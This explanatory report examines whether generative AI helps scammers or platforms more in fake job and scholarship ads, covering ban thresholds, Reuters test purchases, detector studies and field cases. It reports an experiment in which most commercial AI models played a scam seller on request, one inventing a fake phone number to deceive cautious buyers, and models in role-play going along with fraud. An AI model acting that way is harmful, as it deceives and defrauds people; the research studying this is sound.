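A platform rarely knows for certain that an advertiser is a scammer. Usually it has an estimate, say a probability *q*. If it bans the account, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, and the mistake costs *F*. If it leaves the account alone, it misses a scammer with probability *q*, which costs *M*. Banning is the cheaper choice when *qM* is greater than (1 − *q*)*F*, and rearranging this gives a threshold:

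*t* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The platform should ban an advertiser when *q* is above *t*. *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* (Sheng and Ling) gives this rule, and *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions can have costs too. If *t* is 95%, then *F* / *M* = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. So a company that bans only at 95%, as Meta reportedly did, behaves as if one wrongful ban were as bad as 19 missed scammers.

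The threshold depends heavily on whose costs *M* includes. Suppose a wrongful ban costs the platform $1,900 in lost advertising, and a missed scammer costs it $100 in complaints and lost trust. The threshold is then 95%. If the platform also counted the $1,000 that the scammer takes from job seekers, *M* would be $1,100 and the threshold would fall to 63%. A company can apply the formula without counting other people's losses, and the scammer's payments for ads reduce *M* further from the company's point of view.

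Milder measures have lower thresholds. Suppose an identity check drives away half of all scammers and costs the platform $20 per honest advertiser checked, because some of them give up. With *M* still at $100, the check is worthwhile whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 20 / (20 + 50), or 29%. Friction is appealing in large part because it lets the platform act on suspicions much too weak to justify a ban.

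In practice, a classifier's score may not be a true probability. A "95%" from an advertising classifier could correspond to a real probability of 80% or 99%. Sheng and Ling compared the theoretical threshold with one chosen by testing different values on training data, and the one chosen by testing did better on nine of twelve standard datasets.

A rise in the number of scams should also raise the estimated probability that a given ad is a scam. Elkan shows how to correct a probability when one class becomes more common. If scammers submit ten times as many ads and nothing else changes, the odds that any given ad is a scam also rise tenfold, so an ad that should have scored 66% before the increase should score 95% after it. A platform that kept its estimates up to date would block more ads without changing its threshold, and its recall would rise, so the figure of 20,000 scam ads in the first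 example is somewhat pessimistic. But the correction only works if the new scam ads look like the old ones, and generative tools may well change how they look.

### Why scammers might gain more

Many of the clues that reviewers and users rely on came from scammers' lack of skill or time. If half of all scam ads contained clumsy grammar, compared with 5% of honest ads, noticing it would multiply the odds of a scam by ten. Once scammers write with a language model, that clue is gone. Looking for signs of AI instead doesn't help much, because honest advertisers use the same tools, and detecting generated text may not be possible anyway. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) surveys earlier work on fake customer reviews, including studies in which both people and advanced language models had trouble recognizing generated text.

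Scammers may also lose a reason to write implausible offers. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examines why a famous type of scam email kept naming a country that many readers associate with fraud. About half of the emails in one online collection mentioned Nigeria. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to hours of correspondence, and most people who reply will realize it is a scam before they pay. Herley argues that an absurd story helps the scammer by putting these people off at the start.

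Suppose each victim pays $500 and each conversation costs the scammer $10 in labor. Replying to everyone is then profitable only if more than one in 50 respondents sends money. If a chatbot cuts the cost to $0.10, the threshold falls to one in 5,000. The scammer can then afford to run a sober, believable job ad that attracts many skeptical applicants, and such an ad is harder for a platform to tell from a real one. Cheap conversations would also weaken one of Herley's suggested defenses, wasting scammers' time with fake victims, because each wasted chat would cost only ten cents.

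Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, told ten commercially available models to play the seller in a common marketplace scam, where the item is free and the buyer pays a delivery fee in advance. The prompt described the task plainly and used no tricks to get around safety training. Each model also played the buyer, at four levels of caution. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, usually by the third turn, and running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation, while one, Grok, refused every time.

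Only the most cautious buyers, who wanted to know who they were dealing with, usually kept their money. Some models responded by inventing an identity. Kimi, a Chinese model, gave these buyers a made-up phone number in 16 conversations, and they paid in all 16. This is relevant to job seekers because a careful applicant might also ask for a recruiter's name and number.

The payment rates in this experiment are probably a poor guide to how real people would behave, because the buyers were language models that had been told to want the furniture and knew they were in a simulation. The cost figures are more useful. A task scam takes weeks rather than three turns, but even if it needed a hundred times as much text, it would cost around $2.50 per payment. Prices have also been falling quickly, and *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a given level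 of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 in three years. The paper describes most of the attacks it studied as still too expensive to be profitable, but predicts that this will change.

### Why platforms might gain more

Platforms can use the same models and have more information to apply them to. A reviewer can see the advertiser's payment history, the age of its website and its past behavior, while a scammer sees only whether an ad ran. PPC Land gives the example of a real financial firm and an imitator that run nearly identically worded ads but differ in all of these other respects. Falling model prices also matter more to a platform than to any one scammer, because the platform has to check every ad, including 49 honest ones for each scam in the example above.

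The defenders' case depends heavily on *A* staying high, and the evidence on this is mixed. Most platforms send a code to a phone number when someone opens an account, but sellers offer ways around this check. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) presents an index of their prices. The average worldwide price of a verification was $0.08 for a Meta account and $0.11 for a TikTok or LinkedIn account, each less than 1% of the $20 rise in the worked example.

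The researchers' attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts worked 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. Prices also varied by country, averaging $4.93 across platforms in Japan and $0.10 in the UK. The researchers attributed Japan's high price to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. So regulation can raise the price of a fake account, though even the Japanese price would deter few scammers who expect to make hundreds of dollars. An advertiser account also needs a payment method, some history and sometimes identity documents, and the index doesn't include the cost of these. If *A* is high, they must be the reason.

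Generators also don't obviously make it easier to get the money out. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) studied the theft of online banking passwords in the United States. Stolen passwords sold for at most about 5% of the money in the account, which suggests that emptying the account was the hard part. Banks can usually reverse a suspicious transfer, so thieves need a "money mule", someone who receives the stolen money and sends it on by a method that can't be reversed. One industry report from the time estimated that there were as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each available mule.

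The argument only partly applies to job scams. The thieves Florêncio and Herley describe take money without permission, and US banks have to refund the victims. Someone who pays an "activation fee" for a fake job authorizes the transfer, so they generally have a weaker claim to a refund. But the scammer still needs accounts to receive the money, and banks freeze those accounts once they notice the fraud.

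Thieves also use fake jobs, such as "account manager" for a foreign firm, to recruit mules. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim through a mule, who keeps $900 and sends on $8,100. When the bank reverses the first transfer, the mule has lost $8,100. If generative tools make fake job ads cheaper and more convincing, they could make mules easier to find, easing the shortage that this part of the defenders' case depends on.

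Platforms can succeed without stopping every scam. Gurley and Allen's interviewees aimed to make fraud "not worth the effort", meaning that *A* + *c* should exceed *pR*. Herley likewise treats costs, rather than the risk of arrest, as the main limit on online criminals. But the interviewees also described platforms as competing to be the most frustrating for scammers, so one platform's gain may come partly at another's expense.

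### Observations that would tell them apart

The most direct evidence that scammers are gaining would be a rise in the prevalence of scam ads, measured by the same method over several years. The rise would probably be fastest in smaller languages, where clumsy translation used to give scams away and platforms have fewer reviewers.

Test purchases, in which researchers submit rule-breaking ads to see whether they run, could separate the effect of the ad from that of the account. A researcher would submit a clumsy fake job ad and a polished one from matched accounts. If the polished one passes much more often, then *p* depends on the clues that generators remove. If the two pass or fail together, the result probably depends mostly on the account and its payment details. Submitting 20 versions of an ad from one account, and then one version from each of 20 accounts, would show how well the platform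 links the versions to each other.

Cheap ads also make accounts more valuable to scammers, so if accounts are the bottleneck, aged and verified ones should become more expensive as generators improve. The Cambridge researchers saw something similar before national elections, when the price of fake accounts rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, probably because of demand from influence campaigns. If account prices held steady while the number of scam ads grew, that would suggest accounts were never much of an obstacle.

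Losses per victim could also help show how cheap generation changes scams. If it makes small scams profitable, there should be more victims with smaller losses. If it mainly makes the conversations more persuasive, individual losses may grow.

Lerman and colleagues tried to separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same years by comparing the days before and after OpenAI released new models or cut prices. They used 13.8 million reviews on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses, with verified reviews, which Trustpilot had linked to a real transaction, as the control group. In the week after a release or price cut, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, which the researchers take as a sign that firms were using AI to attack competitors. The change came from new models rather than price cuts, which fits the idea that text was already so cheap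 that only better quality made a difference.

Researchers could do the same with ads, comparing new or unverified advertisers with established ones in the weeks around the release of a new image or video model. Outsiders would see only the ads that had passed review, as Lerman and colleagues saw only the reviews that Trustpilot had not removed. That is less of a problem than it sounds, because a new model becomes available to scammers and platforms at about the same time, so a change in the number of scam ads that get through would measure the net effect on both.

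## Controlled tests of ad review and scam detectors

The simplest way to find out whether a platform would run a scam ad is to submit one. This tests the whole process, from the advertiser's account to the replies, but usually with only a few ads. In a laboratory test, researchers collect scam messages or job posts, mix in honest ones, and count how many a detector classifies correctly. They can use thousands of examples, but the detector usually gets only text, with no information about an advertiser.

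### The Reuters test purchase

In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz ran ads on Facebook and Instagram that promised a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He describes the test in *How Meta's 'Trusted Experts' helped me run scam ads on Facebook*, a Reuters article reprinted by Nation.Africa. The ads showed cash and cryptocurrency raining down on a man at his computer and promoted an invented business with a flimsy website. Horwitz used his real name and told the companies he dealt with that he intended to break Meta's rules.

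Meta's systems shut down an early ad that Horwitz bought as an ordinary advertiser. He then advertised through resellers of accounts belonging to Meta's large agency partners. These accounts have extra protection, because a person is supposed to look at any ad the software flags before Meta takes it down. The ads began to go live within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 users in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. In four days they brought in well over 100 clicks and more than three dozen inquiries, including one from a man in North Carolina who had seen the ad while "up all night looking for work". Horwitz told everyone who replied that he was a reporter and that the offer was too good to be true.

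Horwitz budgeted about $300 for the ads, or roughly $8 per inquiry, and each reseller charged a signup fee of $30 or less plus a commission. If a real scammer had run the campaign and just one person who inquired had sent $500, it would probably have made a profit.

The wording of these ads showed that they were scams, and Meta's systems apparently detected this when the ad came from an ordinary account. In this case the account seems to have mattered more than the ad, which suggests that a better text generator would have helped Horwitz less than a better account did. But he was one tester on one company's platforms, and he doesn't say whether the rejected ad was identical to the ones that ran.

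It is also unclear how far the result applies to job ads. A promise of 10% a week clearly breaks Meta's rules against get-rich-quick schemes, but a fake job ad may not break any written rule. According to the Reuters articles republished by The Pulitzer Prizes, Meta staff checked 146 scams that the Singapore police had reported and found that only 23% violated the letter of Meta's policies. The rest included job ads from people posing as major technology companies. A fake job ad might therefore have run from an ordinary account too.

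Horwitz could not target Taiwan or Singapore, even with a protected account, because both require advertisers to verify their identity.

### The variants Meta's own tool offered

Before Horwitz published his ads, a Meta feature called Advantage+ used AI to generate ten alternatives with new text and new pictures, including AI-generated people of different ethnicities. One included the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and offered a steady weekly income from a "proven system". Meta suggested that he approve all ten so that its system could test them against each other and spend his money on those that performed best. He declined, partly because some of the claims would have broken Reuters' rule against making false statements.

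The original ad asked whether people wanted a return on their money. The generated one offered an income to people who were short of money, which is much closer to how a recruitment scam begins. Meta's tool presumably favors whatever wording attracts responses, so its ads could come to resemble scams without anyone intending to deceive.

The tool also does work that a scammer would otherwise have to do. It made the variants for Horwitz, and the platform would have found the most effective one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the company would be able to produce around 4,000 versions of an ad and test which works best. Honest employers benefit as much as scammers do, and a platform could check an ad for implausible promises before offering to improve it. Horwitz turned the variants down, so his test doesn't show whether they would have passed review or drawn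 more replies.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that company policy prohibits these partners from working with foreign resellers. After Reuters presented its evidence, Meta took down its public directory of partner agencies and put some of the partners, and the program itself, under review. Meta also told Fortune (2025) that it had proactively detected and disabled more than 99% of the resellers' accounts found to be violating its fraud policies. Like Google's 99% figure, this leaves out any accounts the company missed.

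### Other test purchases

In a 2024 test described by Fortune (2024), the campaign group Global Witness submitted the same eight ads containing election misinformation to several platforms and withdrew them before they could run. TikTok approved four, Facebook approved one, and YouTube did best. TikTok replied that the four had passed only the first stage of moderation and had never run, and Meta called the test "extremely limited in scope".

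Both objections are partly valid. Withdrawing an ad before it runs protects the public, but it means later checks can't catch it. Horwitz's ads ran, so his test covered later checks too, at least for a few days. The tests were also small, which makes them better for showing that a bad ad can get through than for comparing platforms. The gap between four approvals and one could easily be due to chance. A platform that approves one in ten fake job ads would still reject all eight ads in a test this small about 43% of the time.

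Published test purchases have mostly used political or investment ads, and none from 2025 or 2026 seem to have used job or scholarship ads. One reason may be ethical, since a convincing fake job ad would attract people who need work, and they might send personal details before the tester could stop them.

### Detectors trained on old job posts

Research on detecting fake jobs relies heavily on one public collection, the Employment Scam Aegean Dataset. It contains 17,880 job posts from 2012 to 2014, of which 866 are fake. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ahmed, Raza and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier detectors with accuracies of up to 99.9%. Accuracy, the share of all posts labeled correctly, is a poor measure when fakes are rare. In this dataset, a program that labeled every post genuine would be 95.2% accurate without catching any scams.

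*Detecting Fake Job Postings Using Bidirectional LSTM* (Pillai, 2023) reports 98.71% accuracy for a neural network that reads each text both forwards and backwards. In a test set of 3,576 posts, the network caught 144 of about 173 fakes and wrongly flagged about 17 genuine posts.

| Detector | Accuracy | Fakes caught (recall) | Flagged posts that were fake (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every post genuine | 95.2% | 0% | none flagged |
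| Random forest (Pillai) | 97.0% | 40% | 97% |
| LightGBM, another method using decision trees (Pillai) | 98.2% | 66% | 94% |
| Bidirectional network (Pillai) | 98.7% | 83% | 89% |
| Plain neural network (Ahmed and colleagues) | 97.4% | 68% | 76% |

The random forest's accuracy is less than two percentage points below the best network's, but it misses 60% of the fakes, compared with 17% for the network. Pillai's network wrongly flagged about 0.5% of genuine posts. If 0.2% of posts were fake, as in an earlier example, only about 25% of the posts it flagged would be fake.

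Some of the highest scores probably come from a flaw in the testing. Ahmed and colleagues report versions of their detector that catch more than 99% of fakes with a precision of about 97%. They trained these versions with oversampling, which blends the features of the fake posts in the collection into artificial ones to give the model more examples. This is reasonable for training but misleading in a test. Their reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about 28% of the test posts were fake, compared with 5% of the original collection. Their oversampling would produce almost exactly that share, so the test set very likely contained artificial fakes, some perhaps blended from posts the model had already seen. Without oversampling, their detector caught 68% of fakes, or 72% when mistakes on fakes counted for more in training. Two of the earlier detectors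 they list with accuracies above 99% also used oversampling, though it may not have affected their test data.

The posts are also old. In 2012 nobody was writing job ads with a language model, and task scams were probably rare. The posts have fields for a company profile, requirements and benefits, whereas an ad on a phone may have one picture and two sentences. Pillai divided the collection at random into training and test posts, which tests whether a detector can recognize more scams of the same kind from the same years, but a platform has to recognize future scams.

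Newer collections are small. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026) uses 464 job ads, 164 of them linked to verified cases of forced labor. The paper warns that models trained on ads from 2022 to 2024 may not work on later ones, but it does not test this for lack of suitable ads from 2025 onwards. The honest ads came from employers whose reputations partner organizations had vetted, which leaves out little-known honest employers, probably the hardest to tell from scammers. *The Traffickers' Pitch* (2026) deals with the rarity of risky ads more directly, giving them more weight in training and using measures that show how well a model finds them when most ads are harmless.

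### When a language model writes the text

Fake recruiters need believable profiles as well as ads. Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2023), in *The Looming Threat of Fake and LLM-generated LinkedIn Profiles*, collected 1,800 genuine LinkedIn profiles and 600 fake ones, and had ChatGPT write 1,200 more. Their detectors, trained on genuine profiles and fakes made by people, correctly classified 94% to 96% of new profiles of the same kinds. When the fakes came from ChatGPT, accuracy fell to 71% to 76%, on a test where guessing would score 50%. The detectors' other scores imply that they missed roughly half of the generated profiles.

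Adding 20 generated profiles to the training data brought accuracy back to about 90% for most versions of the detector. Liu and colleagues similarly found at Meta that a model could learn a new moderation task from very few examples. These results suggest that a platform can recover quickly from a new kind of generated scam once it has identified some examples.

But the retrained detector may have learned to recognize ChatGPT rather than fraud. Ayoobi and colleagues labeled every ChatGPT-written profile as fake and collected the genuine ones between June 2022 and February 2023, when few honest people would have used ChatGPT for this. A detector that relies on ChatGPT's style would now flag many honest job seekers and employers. The reverse experiment supports this reading. When the researchers trained detectors only on generated fakes, accuracy on fakes made by people was between 57% and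 69%, so the detectors had trouble picking up what the two kinds of fake have in common.

Estimating how much generated text a large collection contains is much easier than judging a single ad. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) describes a statistical method for estimating this share in documents such as press releases and job postings. In trials on press releases where the true share of generated text ranged from 0% to 25%, the estimates were always two to three percentage points too high. Such a steady error has little effect on comparisons over time. Researchers could therefore use such a method to track the spread of generated text in an ad library, but a platform couldn't use it to decide which ads to block.

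Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Scam Shield*, tested detectors on scam messages that a language model had rewritten in a calmer, more professional tone. One original, written in clumsy English, offered $5,000 a month for part-time work as a "representative" handling collections and bookkeeping. The rewritten version kept the job, pay and contact details but read like an ordinary job ad.

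Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, correctly classified 59% of messages in a test set that included rewritten ones, compared with 70% for Claude 3 Haiku and 78% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training the small model on 20,000 messages, a third of them rewritten scams, raised its accuracy to 87%. Adding four simpler classifiers, with the language model used only when they disagreed, raised it to 90%. The trained model scored 88% and 82% on two collections of more ordinary messages, so rewriting no longer seemed to lower its accuracy much.

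The combined system caught 84% of recruitment scams, compared with 97% of finance scams and 73% of romance scams. The 84% figure may overstate how well the system would work on job ads, because Chang and colleagues' example of an honest recruitment message is a note asking a colleague to confirm a meeting. That is much easier to tell from a scam than a real job offer would be.

Training against one generator may also give little protection against another. *SoK* (2025) reviews research on generated phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted organization, usually to steal passwords) and tests detectors on messages that different models wrote from the same instructions. Changing the model significantly changed every detector's detection rate, with some doing better and others worse. Scammers can switch to a new model as soon as it comes out, so a platform that relies on text would have to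 keep collecting examples and retraining.

### Fraud-R1

Language models can also judge an offer without special training. *Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they do this when the scammer keeps improving the pitch. The researchers listed the tactics and aims behind 146 real fraud cases. The language model DeepSeek-R1 then used these lists to write new messages, emails and posts in English and Chinese. After cleaning, 2,141 remained, about 300 of them fake job offers.

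DeepSeek-R1 strengthened each original fraud text three times, first adding details that made it more credible, then time pressure, and finally emotional appeals. Including the originals, this gave 8,564 texts. Yang and colleagues showed them to 15 models, and another language model graded the responses. A model passed if it recognized the fraud and failed if it went along with it. If it asked for more information, it received the next, stronger version. A model that had still not recognized the fraud after four rounds also failed.

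Each model was tested both as an assistant giving advice about the offer and in a role-play as a particular person who had received it. For some of the models, the table gives the share of fake job offers they recognized.

| Model | As an assistant | In role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.67% | 73.67% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.67% | 0.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.67% | 0.33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.67% | 13.67% |
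| GPT-4o | 76.67% | 1.33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.00% | 0.33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.67% | 1.33% |
| GLM-3 Turbo | 2.67% | 0.33% |

Eleven of the 15 models recognized fewer than 2% of fake job offers in role-play. Role-play alone doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o still recognized 77% of impersonation scams in that setting. A model playing a job seeker may treat an attractive offer as its goal. Real employers also ask for documents and personal details, so these requests look less strange from a fake employer than from someone impersonating a celebrity. Yang and colleagues conclude that using language models to screen jobs and submit applications may be risky.

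The assistant setting is closer to what an ad reviewer does. In that setting, results on the same offers ranged from under 3% to almost 98% depending on the model, so a platform's choice of model matters a great deal. Larger models did not always do better, as the smallest Llama model far outperformed the middle one. Most models also did better in English than in Chinese, which is worrying for job seekers who use languages with even less training data.

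Every text in Fraud-R1 is a fraud, so the test can't show how many honest employers a model would block. A model that called every job offer a scam would score 100%. Yang and colleagues also removed ambiguous cases, including a supposedly fake post from the older job collection. It advertised a customer-service role with health and dental insurance and gave no sign of what the scammer wanted. Reviewers most need help with ads like this. The tested models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do better, at least as assistants.

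### Real messages and honest lookalikes

In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) used 2,742 real samples from Reddit, image searches and paid volunteers. They labeled 1,295 as scams, 645 as clean and 802 as uncertain. Even expert annotators couldn't classify the uncertain samples without outside information, such as the sender's address or where a link led.

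The best of nine models, Llama 3.1 70B, chose the right label 65% of the time, while always answering "scam" would have scored 47%. Part of the difficulty lies in the messages, since 29% of the samples were in the uncertain group. A model shown only the text of an ambiguous job offer cannot find out whether the employer exists. The language models struggled less with scams they hadn't seen before than an older type of classifier that the team trained on labeled examples.

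Lu, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, used 175,430 scam conversations that Reddit users posted between 2020 and 2025, including many fake job offers. They simply asked each model whether the text looked like a scam. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams and refused to judge nearly 4%. An open model trained specifically to detect fraud wrongly flagged 60.2% of honest conversations. Llama 3.3, which had no such training, did best, missing 6.9% of scams and flagging 0.5% of honest conversations.

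Even these error rates are probably too low for job ads. The honest examples were everyday conversations, not job offers, so a model could do well by flagging anything that mentioned easy money. Reddit users can also post only the scams they at least suspect, which leaves out the most convincing ones.

Scams are much harder to detect when honest content resembles them. *Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 6,614 videos that includes such lookalikes, among them ordinary advertisements. Leading models that can process video struggled to tell the scams from the lookalikes. Ad reviewers face a similar problem, because honest ads are also meant to sell something.

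Most of these detectors used content alone, so a platform that also uses its account and payment data may do considerably better. A reviewer who could look up the sender would probably find some of the uncertain cases in Topcuoglu and colleagues' collection easy. But a platform can also misuse account data. Meta's systems had enough information to stop Horwitz's ad when it came from an ordinary account, and privileges on the other accounts appear to have kept his later ads running.

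## Fake job and scholarship advertisements found on platforms

Horwitz invented his scam for a test. Police, journalists, fact-checkers and security companies have also collected job and scholarship offers that real scammers put on social media, with far more evidence about jobs than scholarships. Most of them saw only the finished post and had to guess whether AI had made it. AI companies can see what scammers generate, but usually not whether a platform ran it. Nobody seems to have published a case in which someone lost money to a paid job or scholarship ad that was proven to be AI-generated.

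### Job ads in the Middle East and North Africa

Group-IB appears to have the largest collection made up only of fake job ads, with more than 1,500. Most targeted Egypt, the Gulf states, Algeria, Tunisia, Morocco, Iraq and Jordan. Group-IB doesn't explain how it searched, whether it counted near-identical ads separately, or how it confirmed that each one was a scam. It lists recurring phrases, such as "daily income", "easy tasks" and "work from phone", and recommends tracking the scam by its keywords, so it may well have searched for phrases like these. That method would miss fake ads that read like ordinary vacancies and would make fake job ads look more alike than they are.

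Group-IB also gives no figures for impressions or for how long the ads ran. The platforms could have removed many of them within hours. So the collection is good evidence that fake job ads get past review on several large platforms, but it can't show how often this happens.

The scammers posed as e-commerce platforms far more often than as anyone else. Such platforms suit this scam because they could plausibly pay people to rate products. Group-IB sells a service that monitors misuse of companies' brands, so it may also have found more ads that copy a known brand than ads from invented employers.

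The pay in the ads was always above the local average salary. Group-IB does not mention AI, though a language model could adapt an ad to each country and dialect in minutes. Each country had its own Telegram channel and a person in charge of admitting new recruits. That person could presumably have written the local ad by hand.

Recruiters asked applicants where they had seen the ad and requested a screenshot of it. Group-IB thinks casual questions like this serve to lower suspicion. The answers would also show the scammers which ads were bringing in applicants.

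The ads varied by country, but the scammers reused much of their other material. Their websites had the same fake login page and sent people to WhatsApp or Telegram in the same way. Their messaging accounts had similar names, recycled profile photos and identical scripts. A platform that looked for these similarities could catch ads with very different wording, but most of the similarities are visible only after the first click. Group-IB also wants platforms to verify job advertisers more strictly.

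*Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams that arrive by text message, WhatsApp or Telegram, describes nearly the same operation with a different opening. The sender claims to have found the person's résumé on a site such as Indeed or LinkedIn and offers $250 to $500 a day. It then follows the usual pattern of a task scam, with cryptocurrency deposits that grow from $100 to $300 to $800 or more over weeks or months.

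If platforms blocked every fake job ad, task scams could continue with the same recruiters and websites, using unsolicited messages instead. They would probably be less successful, because someone who clicks on a job ad has already shown an interest in the job.

### Malicious apps, stolen logins and borrowed logos

Scammers can also use bait other than jobs. A New Zealand police warning published by Own Your Online in June 2026 is mainly about fake jobs that lead to malicious apps, but police had also seen ads for dance classes that required people to install a malicious app to book. Some scammers also disguised their phone numbers as New Zealand ones. Police did not give a number of victims, separate paid ads from ordinary recruitment posts, or mention AI.

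Workplace Journal's *Rising AI-generated fake job adverts becoming harder to detect, warns CV-Library* (2026) reports that the job board CV-Library blames AI for fake ads, including some that impersonated Spotify and Meta. The ads led to websites that imitated a real hiring process and asked applicants to log in with a social media or email account. CV-Library has a commercial interest in this warning, since it gains if job seekers come to distrust ads found elsewhere. A convincing ad is also weak evidence of AI, because a scammer can copy a real Spotify vacancy.

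Scammers could use these stolen logins to run more fake job ads. If an applicant manages a company's Facebook page, the password may also give the scammer access to an established advertiser account.

Fact-checkers in Africa tend to be more cautious about attributing images to AI. In South Africa, The Citizen's *Fake job scam alert* covers Facebook posts about nonexistent police traineeships, illustrated with uniformed people and police logos. It concludes that the picture "appears" to be AI-generated. Piga Firimbi, a Kenyan fact-checking outlet, found a Facebook page that offered fake Red Cross jobs in Kenya. The page had published almost the same text for Zambia, South Sudan and South Africa, so the scammers seem to have written it once and changed the country. The outlet thought the images were either AI-generated or digitally altered.

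Africa Check's *Scam Alert! KCB Bank Kenya Has Not Advertised Thousands of Jobs* (2026) exposed a fake bank recruitment drive without mentioning AI. The bank's careers page didn't list the jobs, and applications went to an Outlook address that had appeared in earlier fake ads. Both findings are much stronger evidence of fraud than a strange-looking picture, and would still hold if the picture looked flawless. These African cases all involve posts on Facebook pages or in groups, and nothing indicates that anyone paid to promote them.

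Job boards also carry suspicious advertisements. *The Traffickers' Pitch* covers posts from 20 sites, mostly Chinese-language boards in the United States. On the ten sites where the researchers had both safe and risky posts, they labeled 3,612 of 96,818 as risky, or 3.7%. The share was 1.9% on the largest board and 19% on another. One risky post offered masseuses in Atlanta more than $10,000 a month. The label refers to signs of deceptive recruitment, so some of these employers may have been offering real jobs on terrible terms.

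Of the 6,484 risky posts across all 20 sites, 2,816 were distinct, so each appeared about 2.3 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for the safe posts. This repetition is a useful clue that a post is risky, but scammers could make it less useful by varying their posts with a text generator.

### Scholarship ads

There is much less evidence on scholarship scams. Nobody seems to have published a collection of paid scholarship ads comparable to Group-IB's, and the best investigation of paid posts is several years old. The recent cases with good evidence of AI use involve ordinary posts rather than paid ads.

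Shuaibu's investigation in Nigeria cites statistics from January 2023, so it probably dates from 2023 or a little later. Shuaibu documented more than 20 sponsored Facebook posts that offered scholarships, jobs, mobile data and government COVID-19 loans from a program that had already expired, but doesn't say how many were about scholarships. The scammers often used the same images and design on several accounts. They paid to promote the posts through inactive Facebook pages, and in many cases a suspicious user who visited the page would not find the post there.

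One of the posts led to a man who called himself Williams Petro. He told the reporter that he worked in cryptocurrency and lived in Ukraine, and at first did not mention scholarships. A few weeks later he wrote again and asked for $150 for a visa and a $100 registration fee, which he cut to $50 because the reporter was a "beginner". During the chat, Facebook displayed a warning about messages from strangers. The reporter searched for one of Petro's profile pictures and found it on the Twitter account of someone named Adex, supposedly in Florida. Petro's Facebook profile gave his location as Port Harcourt, Nigeria.

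Shuaibu's reporter did most of this with free tools. A reverse image search works only if the scammer copied the picture from somewhere, so it would not have caught an AI-generated portrait. The websites were easier to judge. Scamadviser, which rates how trustworthy websites are, gave a site called Qatar Scholarship one point out of 100, partly because the site was new and its owner's identity was hidden. An automated review system could also check a site's age and whether its owner is hidden before approving an ad.

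Scholarship scams can also spread without advertising. Africa Check entered random letters in the application form on a fake Canadian scholarship site, and the site still offered a free place at the University of Alberta. To reach the visa form, the applicant had to share the offer with 15 friends or five WhatsApp groups. In February 2025, other scammers announced an invented partnership between the Nigerian government and Scholarship Sphere, a real group of students who share scholarship opportunities. According to allAfrica's *Ignore Social Media Posts Promoting Scholarship Opportunities for 'Over 100,000 Nigerian Youth'*, the scammers illustrated the announcement with a photograph of the Nigerian and German presidents shaking hands.

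### AI-generated scholarship videos in the Philippines

The Philippine cases have the best evidence of AI use. VERA Files examined six videos about nonexistent school payments, all published by one Facebook page between May 2 and 5, 2026. The page was less than two weeks old when it published the first one. It posted each video twice, and the posts drew more than 1.5 million views and nearly 11,000 shares in total.

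VERA Files first noticed that the news anchors in three of the videos seemed to have the same face with different hair and clothes. In all six, the voice stressed the wrong syllable of *pasukan*, which changed its meaning from the school season to "to insert". The fact-checkers then sent two videos to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit of the Trusted Information Alliance in India. Its detection tools classified both the picture and the sound as synthetic. One tool rated a frame from the second video 99.9% likely to contain AI-generated content, while another rated it 72% likely.

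The unit also found SynthID, a watermark that Google adds to content made with its AI, in much of the first video's audio. This is the most convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of how the video looks or sounds, but it can only identify content from tools that add the watermark. Mistakes in the voice and faces help only while generators still make them, so fact-checkers probably find it easiest to prove AI use in the poorer fakes.

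The Philippine news site Rappler (2025) relied on weaker evidence in a similar case. A reel showed a news anchor announcing applications for a government science scholarship with a yearly allowance of 90,000 pesos. Rappler pointed to misspelled text in the picture and a 94.5% score from one detector. The video drew more than 48,000 reactions on a page with over 239,000 followers. The real program was also accepting applications that week, so a parent who had heard about the program had good reason to believe the video.

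The websites these videos link to seem to be older than the videos. The clips VERA Files checked led to a blog with 2022 in its address, which the fact-checkers had already flagged at least ten times. Earlier visitors had commented there that the scammers later ask for a one-time password. The links Rappler checked led to a form that had also turned up repeatedly. The schemes now advertise with AI-generated videos but collect data in almost the same way as before. Platforms could have stopped these posts by blocking every link to a known scam page, regardless of who or what made the video.

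Videos can also reach a large audience without AI. In August 2025, a TikTok video with the logos of two government education bodies advertised up to 120,000 pesos a year for students and got 1.8 million views, more than the six AI videos combined. VERA Files did not say that AI was involved. The link on the account's profile led to a product in an online shop, so the account's owner may only have wanted to earn money from visitors.

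### US warnings and AI-built websites

The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General has said little about scholarship ads. In July 2026 it called impersonation the most prevalent scam affecting students and borrowers, and mentioned scholarship scams only in a closing list, along with housing and textbook scams.

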